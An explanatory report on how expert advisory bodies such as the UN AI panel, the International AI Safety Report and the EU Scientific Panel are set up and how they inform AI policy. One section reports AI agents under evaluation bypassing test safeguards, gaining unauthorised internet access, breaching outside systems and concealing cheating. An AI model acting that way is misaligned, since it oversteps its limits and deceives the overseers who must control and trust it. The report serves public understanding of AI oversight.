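# How expert advisory meetings shape government policy on advanced AI

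## What expert advisory bodies on AI are and which exist

An expert advisory body is a group of specialists that a government or international organisation appoints to advise it on a subject. The members write reports, answer questions and sometimes issue warnings, but they cannot issue binding orders. Governments have used such groups for decades on medicines, nuclear power and the climate, and since 2023 they have set up several for artificial intelligence (AI). The public authority that receives the advice and can act on it, such as a regulator or a ministry, is called the agency. The body's mandate is the text that sets out what it may examine, for whom, and with what rights.

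Governments want the advice because they are making decisions about a technology that changes while they deliberate. In July 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI said that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but that the chance to act may pass before the evidence is conclusive, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Experts cannot remove that difficulty, but they can tell a minister how strong the evidence is today and which parts of it specialists dispute.

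### Basic terms

Most of the advice concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable of these models at a given time. Companies increasingly run such models as agents. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) describes an agent as performing tasks independently on behalf of a user, whereas a chatbot responds to prompts.

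An evaluation tests what a model can do or what it tends to do. A model that can break into a computer network may never try, or it may try whenever a break-in would raise its test score. An advisory panel therefore needs to know about both the model's abilities and its tendencies.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a risk can significantly affect the EU market through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by more than 100 experts, uses the term differently. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development, the report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and its systemic risks include effects on labour markets and human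 autonomy. It classes cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction. An official who copies a sentence about systemic risk from the report into an EU paper has therefore probably changed its meaning.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses the term loss of control for cases where people can't reliably steer, restrict or halt an AI system that acts autonomously. The word "reliably" is important because engineers may manage to switch off a misbehaving system and still have no assurance that they could do it the next time.

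### Regulators, evaluators and summits

An advisory body can suggest what the European Commission's AI Office should ask companies, but it has none of the AI Office's enforcement powers. The AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it gained these powers over the companies that provide them on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first requests for information, which are formal demands for documents or answers. They came in two batches, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One asked about safety, security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not yet published detailed summaries of their training data. A company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine, and the AI Office can follow up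 an insufficient answer by evaluating the model itself.

An evaluator produces its own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models, while the UN panel synthesises and analyses existing research. The institute can also move fast. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, it published cyber tests within six days of Anthropic revealing its model Mythos, and the British government then wrote to business leaders. A panel that meets a few times a year will struggle to match that speed. The institute's weakness is access to models. Farrell, an analyst whose argument the newsletter summarises, points out that the British approach relies on companies' goodwill, whereas the AI Act gives the AI Office a legal basis to seek some oversight of a model headed for the EU market. Evaluating models and synthesising research overlap in practice, since the institute also houses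 the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

At a summit, political leaders meet and issue a declaration or a commitment. Experts may attend, but politicians choose the wording. The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The UN's own account, published in allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), says he called on them to begin discussions on one. Both accounts may be accurate, and such differences are normal for a summit.

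Governments also convene some expert meetings that aren't tied to a particular decision by an agency. For example, Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of that meeting, sets out research problems to encourage public and private funders to invest in them.

The International AI Safety Report and the network of national AI institutes both grew out of one series of summits. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in England, and the nations there also mandated the report. An interim edition came out shortly before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where governments agreed to link their national institutes and 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. France called its summit of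 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment; the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement. The second full edition of the report appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records a session on the report on 20 February, in the week of the summit, with its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and the head of the British institute, Adam Beaumont. The hosts' focus moved from safety to action to impact in a little over two years while the report kept its subject, which is some argument for giving experts a mandate separate from the host's agenda.

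### The bodies at work in December 2026

An assessment body reviews the research for every government at once. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is one such body. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), its 40 members produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when they think them necessary. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days. The panel will not set rules or enforce standards, according to its *FAQ*. Its members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March 2026, met in person in Madrid in April and released a preliminary report on 1 July.

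The UN's panel of AI scientists may examine only non-military AI, a large restriction that leaves it no mandate to study the weaponisation of AI. Guterres said at Bridgetown that the capacity to weaponise AI lay with two countries and a limited number of companies, which he called "an extremely dangerous development", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

The International AI Safety Report does similar work but is set up differently. The British government commissioned it, and the experts who write it have full discretion over its content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Government nominees sit on a separate advisory panel, which helps shape the report's scope and reviews drafts. Bengio and his co-authors count 29 nations on that panel, plus the UN, the EU and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.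 IISD names only 28 nations, and neither the United Kingdom nor the United States is among them. The United Kingdom, as the commissioning government, may be the 29th.

An agency panel works much closer to decisions. The EU's Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, its core tasks are to alert the AI Office to systemic risks, advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and support market surveillance. The Commission appointed the panel and a larger Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

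The Advisory Forum is a stakeholder body, so its members bring interests as well as knowledge. The European Commission chose 174 of them from industry, civil society and academia. The five permanent members are the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), its cybersecurity agency and three standards organisations (FRA, 2026). On 16 November the Forum elected one co-chair for commercial views and another for non-commercial views, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The Commission also has a standing ethics group, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, whose latest advice on AI dates from November 2026.

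The network of national institutes is strictly speaking an association of evaluators rather than an advisory body, but its joint tests inform many of the same governments. The US and UK governments also have their own advisory committees, which operate under national rules.

| Body | Founder | Size | Output | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | 40 members | Annual report; thematic briefs | All UN member states, through the Global Dialogue |
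| International AI Safety Report | UK government, on a mandate from the Bletchley summit | Over 100 experts; advisory panel of nominees from 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU | Review of the science | Policymakers in general |
| EU Scientific Panel | European Commission, under Article 68 of the AI Act | 60 members | Alerts; advice on classifying and evaluating models | AI Office and national authorities |
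| EU Advisory Forum | European Commission, under Article 67 of the AI Act | 174 members and 5 permanent ones | Opinions, recommendations and written contributions | Commission and AI Board |
| Network of national AI institutes | Governments, after the Seoul summit of 2024 | 10 founding members | Joint tests and shared methods | Members' governments |

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and belongs to the EU panel, so a minister should count agreement among them as rather less than three independent opinions. The advisory bodies are also new. The Forum adopted its rules of procedure only in November 2026, and the EU panel first met in person a week later.

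### The incidents of 2026

Several of these bodies worked on the same events in the autumn of 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the UN panel, as summarised by Global Issues, the agents bypassed the test's safeguards, coordinated across separate runs, gained unauthorised internet access, and concealed attempts to cheat. Around 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that Anthropic had traced those breaches to misconfigured evaluations. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, told an industry summit in Dublin on 14 October that such incidents were "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet", according to The Straits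 Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit*. By then the UN panel had published a brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, and the EU panel had held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October.

### Four ways in which advice constrains

An advisory body can change what a company or a government does with AI even if it cannot give orders. It has some influence over an AI programme if the agency consults it before deciding, if it can warn of problems, if the agency must respond to it, or if its findings are public. A body may meet several of these conditions.

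Consultation has its effect early, while a decision is still easy to change. After its October meeting, the EU panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The requests covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and any changes the companies had since made to their safety practices. An adviser's question can therefore become part of a legal demand to a company. It is hard to judge how much the panel added, because the Commission has not separated the panel's questions from the AI Office's.

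The drawback of consultation is that the agency usually picks the subject. The Advisory Forum gives opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them, and in November the AI Office brought it a set of possible topics. The ethics group has more freedom because it can begin work on its own initiative, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's page *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. That right matters most when a subject is awkward for the agency.

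When an expert panel raises an alarm, the experts decide when the agency has to pay attention. The EU panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a formal warning about a general-purpose model. The UN panel can issue a thematic brief whenever it sees the need, and its first was on Hugging Face. The AI Office can demand documents from the company concerned, whereas a UN brief goes to 193 governments and the UN has no AI regulator to act on it. False alarms damage a panel's credibility, so it has reason to issue warnings sparingly.

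An agency with a duty to respond to recommendations can still reject them, but its officials must put their reasons in writing. For example, the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and cannot order changes, but the Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations in writing within 90 days and give reasons for refusing any. Governments have no such duty to respond to the UN panel's findings. The panel's co-chairs may update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear states' views, and the resolution only "encourages" UN agencies to take the panel's work into consideration.

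When an advisory body publishes its findings, legislators, journalists, investors and rival companies can read them even if the agency it advises stays silent. This works only if the government can't edit the findings first. The UN panel's findings need no UN approval, and the Safety Report's writers have a similar freedom. EU panel members, however, sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start, which probably makes it easier to show them company information but limits what they can tell the public.

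Public findings can also give individual experts a platform to say things that their panel is not allowed to say. Two days after the UN brief appeared, Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies themselves admit to catastrophic risks, and he called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The panel he co-chairs has no mandate to prescribe policies such as licensing. The brief did not necessarily prompt the hearing, because the Hugging Face breach had been in the news for two months by then.

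## Choosing an advisory body's mandate and members

Much of what an advisory body can achieve depends on choices its founder makes before the experts first meet. The founder has to decide who picks the experts, who sets their questions, who writes their rules of procedure, and whether they may recommend policy or study military AI. The UN panel is a useful case because several drafts of its founding resolution are public, and they show what governments demanded in 2025 and what they gave up.

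### Who sets the questions

Developing countries wanted governments to take part in the panel's work. In February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025), a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiated together with China, asked for the panel to be structured like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Government representatives would sit in a plenary, states would elect a bureau, and independent scientists would fill the working groups.

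Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, describes the dilemma behind this demand in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Nobody believes the findings if governments can pressure the scientists, but scientists who work in isolation may write reports that no minister can use. Oweke also recalls that the global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. He was a party to the dispute, but the EU's statement fits his account. Its delegate told the Assembly that the EU had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

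The draft of 15 May 2025 offered a compromise. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, it included a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. By June the draft no longer included the plenary. Governments kept only the right to hear the co-chairs and give their views, and the General Assembly's second revised draft would have limited this to once a year.

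The UN panel largely sets its own questions. Its members chose seven themes for their working groups, including advances in AI, economic effects, and human rights and democracy. Governments still try to influence its agenda. When the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, the EU proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, from education to cybersecurity, and India asked the panel to give opportunities as much attention as risks (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Co-chair Ressa named several briefs that the members had discussed, including one on AI and the environment and one on AI and child safety.

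The panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face breach, is the strongest argument for letting experts choose the topics. If the panel had needed to wait for a twice-yearly plenary to agree on the topic, it would probably have published much later.

Because of that freedom, outsiders may suspect the experts of writing about their own specialities. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complain that the panel emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and covered the harms of existing systems in much less depth. They note that this emphasis matches the research agendas of some of the panel's best-known members. They object that the panel never explained how it selected and ranked its topics, so a reader can't tell considered judgement from habit, though they don't doubt those members' integrity. A page of reasons in each report would answer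 most of this objection and take the panel very little effort.

In the EU, both the AI Office and the expert panel's members can choose what the panel works on. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the Commission consults the panel's chair and can then appoint a rapporteur and two contributors for each task. Members may also start work on their own initiative. But the regulation provides fees only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so an expert who pursues an awkward question independently is apparently unpaid. Because the experts are busy, the lack of pay may affect what they work on more than their formal right to choose.

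The founders of an advisory body also have to decide whether its experts may commission new research. The Group of 77 wanted the UN panel to have this power, particularly to fill gaps in knowledge about developing countries. The final resolution limits the panel to existing research. If nobody has studied how AI affects farmers or schools in a poor country, the panel can do little more than report that the evidence is missing.

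### Whether the body may recommend policy

The UN panel's report must be "non-prescriptive", a rule that follows the IPCC's description of its own work as policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Experts may describe a problem and the likely effects of different responses, but they leave the choice of response to governments. For example, the panel could warn in its preliminary report that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it could not advise governments to require independent assessments.

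Bengio, the other co-chair, defended the restriction at the June briefing. He said that making recommendations would quickly politicise the panel and make it harder for members to stick to the facts. Policy choices also depend on values, which differ between countries, and he wanted the Global Dialogue to deal with those.

This is persuasive for a body that reports to 193 governments, but many of them want more. At the same briefing, the Group of 77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and Brazil's delegate said he also expected recommendations. Both had joined the consensus on the resolution ten months earlier. The EU asked the harder question of what the panel should do when its findings clearly point to a response. Bengio said only that the members had kept the line in view throughout their work.

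The line is also hard to draw in practice. Ressa told the delegates that the window to act was open and that the panel was asking them to act. She named no policy, so her statement is probably within the mandate, though a government that dislikes regulation might well disagree. Findings can influence policy even without advice. Tucker and colleagues think the panel's report could encourage governments to intervene case by case and at their own discretion, because it presents existing rules as unfit for frontier models.

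Advisers who may recommend policy can get results that a purely scientific panel can't. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI with a mandate that covered policy. It recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and the General Assembly created both within about a year. The body also proposed a global AI fund, according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025), but the Assembly's resolution contains no such fund.

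The case for allowing recommendations is stronger when the experts advise one agency that applies one law. The AI Act already sets the AI Office's objectives, and the Office needs to know what to do next, so a panel that could only describe the options would be of limited help. The EU panel may therefore give opinions and recommendations. Its secretariat publishes them unless they would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the Union's "strategic interests". That last exception is broad, and an agency might be tempted to use it to withhold advice that embarrasses it.

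### Whether military AI is in scope

Governments tightened the UN panel's exclusion of military AI as they negotiated the General Assembly resolution. In the second revised draft, the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments had decided to set up the panel. The third revised draft stated that the resolution did not cover military development or use. The draft of 17 July applied the exclusion to the panel's own activities, and the final resolution kept that wording.

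The exclusion was probably one of the concessions needed to reach consensus. Governments with military AI programmes had strong reasons to keep 40 foreign scientists away from them, and a single opponent could have forced a vote. Without access to classified work, the panel would also have had little solid evidence on military AI to assess.

Still, the boundary is hard to apply to general-purpose models. The skills that let an agent break into a company's network would be as useful to an army as to a criminal gang. One of the panel's seven working groups covers security, and its brief on Hugging Face dealt with this kind of ability. The EU suggested a brief on malicious use "by non-state actors", which excludes use by states.

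The UN resolution limits the panel to the non-military domain but doesn't define that domain, so the panel has to work out the boundary as it goes. This will cause trouble when members want to write about a civilian model that an army has adopted. Any government that dislikes the draft can say they have exceeded their mandate, and India's delegate has already called for "strict adherence" to the agreed scope. The founder of an advisory body that must exclude military AI could reduce this risk by excluding what armed forces do with a model while expressly allowing experts to study what the model can do.

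### Who writes the rules of procedure

Rules of procedure cover matters such as how members vote, how they record disagreement and what happens when a member has a conflict of interest. Resolution 79/325 contains almost no such rules and doesn't specify who should write them. Oweke explains that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text because it was expedient. By contrast, a plenary of all member states decides the rules for the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart.

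Letting a panel write its own rules keeps governments from using procedure to shape its findings. It also saves time, which the UN panel badly needed because the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 and expected a report in early July. But a panel may then have to invent a rule in the middle of the dispute the rule is meant to settle.

The UN panel came fairly close to that. At their meeting in Madrid in April, less than three months before the deadline, the members asked what would happen if one person objected to a statement strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided that each member would review the finished text and could have a disagreement stated at the end, so nobody had a veto. No member used this option.

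On the day the panel's members were appointed, the United Kingdom's delegate urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage differences of opinion, and to publish the result. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking the panel to publish its method, including the level of agreement it counts as consensus. Critics will find it easier to dismiss an uncomfortable finding if they can't see how the panel reached it. The International AI Safety Report avoided this problem because the UK government publishes the principles and procedures that the report's advisory panel works under on its *International AI Safety Report* page.

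The EU settled more in advance. Its regulation lists subjects that the panel's rules must cover, including voting and the "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless somebody objects in time. The members adopt the rules by simple majority and must publish them and review them at least every two years. This seems the better model, except that the rules need the agreement of the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The agency that receives the advice can therefore block a rule it dislikes. The Commission also formally appoints the chair, on the panel's recommendation, whereas the UN panel elects its own co-chairs.

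Founders thinking about a panel's independence can easily overlook its secretariat. According to Oweke, governments wanted UN staff to give the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI administrative help but stay out of its decisions, and they were unwilling to give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. They asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system instead. The office still coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO. The panel states that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Tucker and colleagues would like a formal firewall, because the office has its own policy aims.

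Funding raises a similar worry. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited donors to contribute, provided the contributions are made public. The panel's report named Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as funders but gave no amounts or conditions. In June Bengio was asking governments to pay for more meetings like the one in Madrid. There is no evidence that a donor has influenced the findings, but a panel that has to ask governments for its travel budget is more exposed to donor influence than one with a fixed income. Tucker and colleagues suggest pooling the contributions so that no donor can be linked to a particular report.

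### Who picks the members

States that choose the experts are more likely to accept their report, but they may choose people who will tell them what they want to hear. Iran insisted during the UN negotiations that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and Rahimi-Midani writes that others quietly agreed. The alternative is to let officials select on merit, which invites the complaint that the officials are unelected.

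The UN talks went back and forth between these positions. In March 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) rejected any selection committee and wanted states to elect the bureau. The May draft proposed a committee of 20, with ten members nominated and elected by states and ten chosen by the Secretary-General. Under the June drafts, the Secretary-General would give "due consideration" to nominations from states and draw up a list for the Assembly to appoint. Global Partners Digital (2025) reported that the Group of 77 and China said that month that they could not support the text. The July draft dropped the reference to state nominations, but the final resolution restored it, so developing countries could still put names forward even though they did not get the plenary.

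The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40 of them.

On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 members of the artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate, who had requested the vote, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The delegate objected to the panel's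 existence, so changing its members would not have resolved the objection. The UN's account gives no reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia. Its delegate said he had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could not oppose him without opposing the other 39 members, so it abstained. Voting on each name would have been worse, because governments could have voted down individual scientists. But if the vote covers the whole list, the founder needs an earlier stage at which anyone can raise a doubt about a candidate and get an answer.

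The vote shows that most governments accepted the selection, including many that had lost the argument over a plenary. The Group of 77 (2026) welcomed the list and recognised Guterres's efforts to ensure broad geographical representation. The 40 members hold 37 nationalities between them, and 19 are women.

Nationality is only a rough measure of whose experience a panel contains. The members from Senegal, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria and Saint Kitts and Nevis all hold posts at universities in the United States, Canada or Switzerland. They may know their home countries very well, and their careers reflect where the research jobs are. But a panel's founder who wants evidence about AI in Dakar or Lagos should probably ask candidates where they work as well as their nationality. The UN rule does limit each employer to two members, and Princeton and ETH Zürich each have two.

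### National quotas on the EU panel

The EU set national quotas for its panel. The Commission must appoint at least one and at most three nationals of each member state and of Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The minimum applies only if the country has a qualified applicant and the panel can still cover the necessary fields. Nationals of these 30 countries must fill at least four-fifths of the seats, or 48 out of 60. The Commission's announcements refer to EFTA countries, but the regulation counts only those in the European Economic Area, so Swiss members don't count towards the 48.

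In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), who works for a member of the European Parliament, objects to the quotas. He writes that national governments forced them on the Commission, which needed the governments' approval for the regulation. Because advanced AI is a young field, he doubts that Malta and Cyprus each have someone ready to advise on its frontier. He wanted the Commission to use the exceptions freely and to look for world-class researchers, younger people who do the technical work, and evaluators from outside the large companies. He thought earlier European expert groups full of generalists had produced mixed results.

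There is a decent case for choosing members by nationality. The panel also helps national authorities to supervise the AI market, and they will find it easier to call on an expert who knows their language and legal system. The cap of three members per country stops the large countries from dominating. The AI rules need the cooperation of 27 governments, each of which is more likely to trust a panel that includes one of its own nationals. The Group of 77's change of tone at the UN suggests that geographical balance can win acceptance.

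The European Commission's list of members includes at least one expert from each of the 27 member states, Norway and Iceland, but none from Liechtenstein, so the minimum is not absolute. Seven countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden) are at the cap of three. In total, 49 members come from the 30 countries, one more than the required 48.

Zenner's fear of a panel of generalists looks exaggerated. The members include Marius Hobbhahn, a German who co-founded the evaluation company Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, a Briton who co-founded the research organisation FAR.AI. Both are the kind of outside evaluator Zenner asked for, and Hobbhahn also counts towards the European quota.

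The quotas may have done more harm by limiting places for candidates from the rest of the world. Only 12 seats were open to them, and the Commission filled 11, with two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one person each from Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine. Much of the work on frontier models happens in the United States and the United Kingdom, so some strong candidates there were probably competing for very few places. Without the names of the hundreds who applied, it is impossible to say whether they were better than the Europeans who got in.

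The EU's process was also slow. The European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) gave 14 September 2025 as the application deadline, and the appointments came more than eight months later, on 1 June 2026. The UN took about three and a half months from the end of its call to the vote. Eight months is a long time to leave seats empty when terms last two years and the field moves this quickly.

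### Ties to companies

Governments argued about their own influence on the UN panel but largely agreed that it needed protection from the technology industry. Even so, Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. The resolution bars UN employees, but not company employees, from membership.

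People with ties to industry are worth including because they know things that outsiders don't. Companies do much of the important research and publish only part of it. Zenner thinks these ties are tolerable if a decent number of members have none and the group as a whole is impartial. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* cautions that an allegation of bias can undermine a report, however competent its authors are.

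During their term, members of the EU panel may not be employed by an AI provider or have a contract with one if that could affect their independence. This rule would almost certainly keep all four of the UN members off the EU panel. It covers only the term of office, so somebody who left a company the week before can join. It may also cause problems for outside evaluators, who often need a contract with a company to test its models.

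The two panels differ as much in what they do with members' declarations.

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Interests to declare | Financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality | Anything that may compromise independence or reasonably appear to, including circumstances of close relatives |
| When | With the nomination, then on an ongoing basis | With the application, before appointment, and whenever circumstances change |
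| Publication | No individual declarations in the preliminary report of July 2026 | Yes, with each member's CV |
| Penalty in the founding text | None | Possible dismissal |

In the UN negotiations, the second revised draft only "encouraged" candidates to disclose their interests, and the next draft required them to. Ressa told the Assembly in June 2026 that the panel also has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can enter its meetings or see its documents. These may work well, but outsiders cannot check. Publishing the members' declarations of interests would help the members too. When Ukraine questioned Neznamov's independence, a public declaration would have let other governments judge the complaint.

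According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations of interests, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish every declaration and set up a committee with rules on when a member must step aside.

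In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied whether financial ties change how outside experts vote when they advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on medicines. She collected the votes and declared financial interests of 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011, a total of 15,739 individual votes on 1,168 questions. She then used a statistical model to compare members with different kinds of ties.

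Members who had a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review were more likely to vote for it, with odds 1.49 times those of members with no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for that company and none of its competitors, the ratio was 4.97. If a member without ties would support the company half the time, these ratios correspond to support about 60% and 83% of the time. But members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. Their odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

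The study can't prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may invite a doctor onto its advisory board because she already thinks well of its drugs, in which case she would have voted for them anyway. The distinction matters less to someone setting up an advisory body, because the committee's vote favours the company in either case.

The results partly support Zenner. An academic who has had grants from several AI companies resembles the FDA advisers with ties on both sides, and Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among them. An employee of a single company is more like the advisers with an exclusive tie. The comparison is loose, because FDA advisers are mostly academics and doctors rather than company staff, and they vote on one product at a time. An employee of Meta or Microsoft has little opportunity to help the firm through a UN report on AI and education. A brief on one company's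 accident is much closer to the FDA's situation, and members who work for that company's rivals also have an interest in the outcome. A recusal rule could keep employees of the company and its rivals out of the drafting while still letting the other members ask them technical questions.

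## Getting evidence to the meeting in time

Most advisory panels run no tests of their own, so they rely on other people's findings. In frontier AI, many of those people work for the companies that built the models. The evidence also goes out of date quickly. A panel can lose its influence because a company did not share a result, or because the result arrived after the minister had decided.

### What a panel can look at

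A panel on AI can draw on roughly five kinds of evidence, including system cards, in which developers describe their models and how they tested them.

| Evidence | Who controls access | What a panel cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The authors and publishers; anyone can read most of them | Whether the results hold for newer or unreleased models |
| System cards | The company that built the model | Which tests or results the company left out |
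| Tests by national AI institutes | The company grants access to the model; the institute decides what to publish | How the model behaves outside the agreed tests, and sometimes which model it was |
| Incident reports | The companies involved, unless a law requires a report | Incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed |
| Confidential company answers | The company and the agency that asked | Whether the answers are complete |

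Companies control most of this evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in its preliminary report that developers largely design the safety tests they run on their own models. Some laws require disclosures, but government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Developers also decide what level of risk would make them hold a model back, without a common standard or outside verification.

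The UN panel depends on the companies too. Its passage on how AI models find software flaws cites Anthropic's announcement of the company's own project. One of the flaws the project found, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Outsiders can confirm a claim like that by inspecting the flaw, but they can't easily find out how many attempts the model needed or how many false alarms it raised, which a minister worried about cyberattacks would want to know.

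Published papers are easier to check, but independent researchers often can't access a model until it is on the market. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African projects that evaluated AI. None of the five that benchmarked models' abilities documented access to a proprietary model before its release, so their evidence came after the company had decided to release it. Research also covers some places much better than others. The UN panel warns that studies of AI's economic effects lean towards advanced economies, large firms and formal work, and may not apply where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

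A panel can learn from incident reports what happened outside a planned test. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases, and EU law will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. But when people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer can't see what they do with it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, its brief on the Hugging Face breach, that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

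Confidential answers mainly help a panel attached to a regulator that can demand them, like the EU's. The UN panel works mostly from public sources, so outsiders can check its findings more easily, but it probably knows less about what happens inside the companies.

Few governments can fill these gaps themselves. The UN panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. A government without its own testers has to rely on the panel's assessment, which often has to rely on what companies say about their own models.

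### A joint test by national institutes

National AI institutes can make up for some of this by pooling their staff and languages. Their network has ten members, according to the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026), and has published three joint exercises. The network released the results of the third, which dealt with AI agents, on 17 July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Every member except the United States took part.

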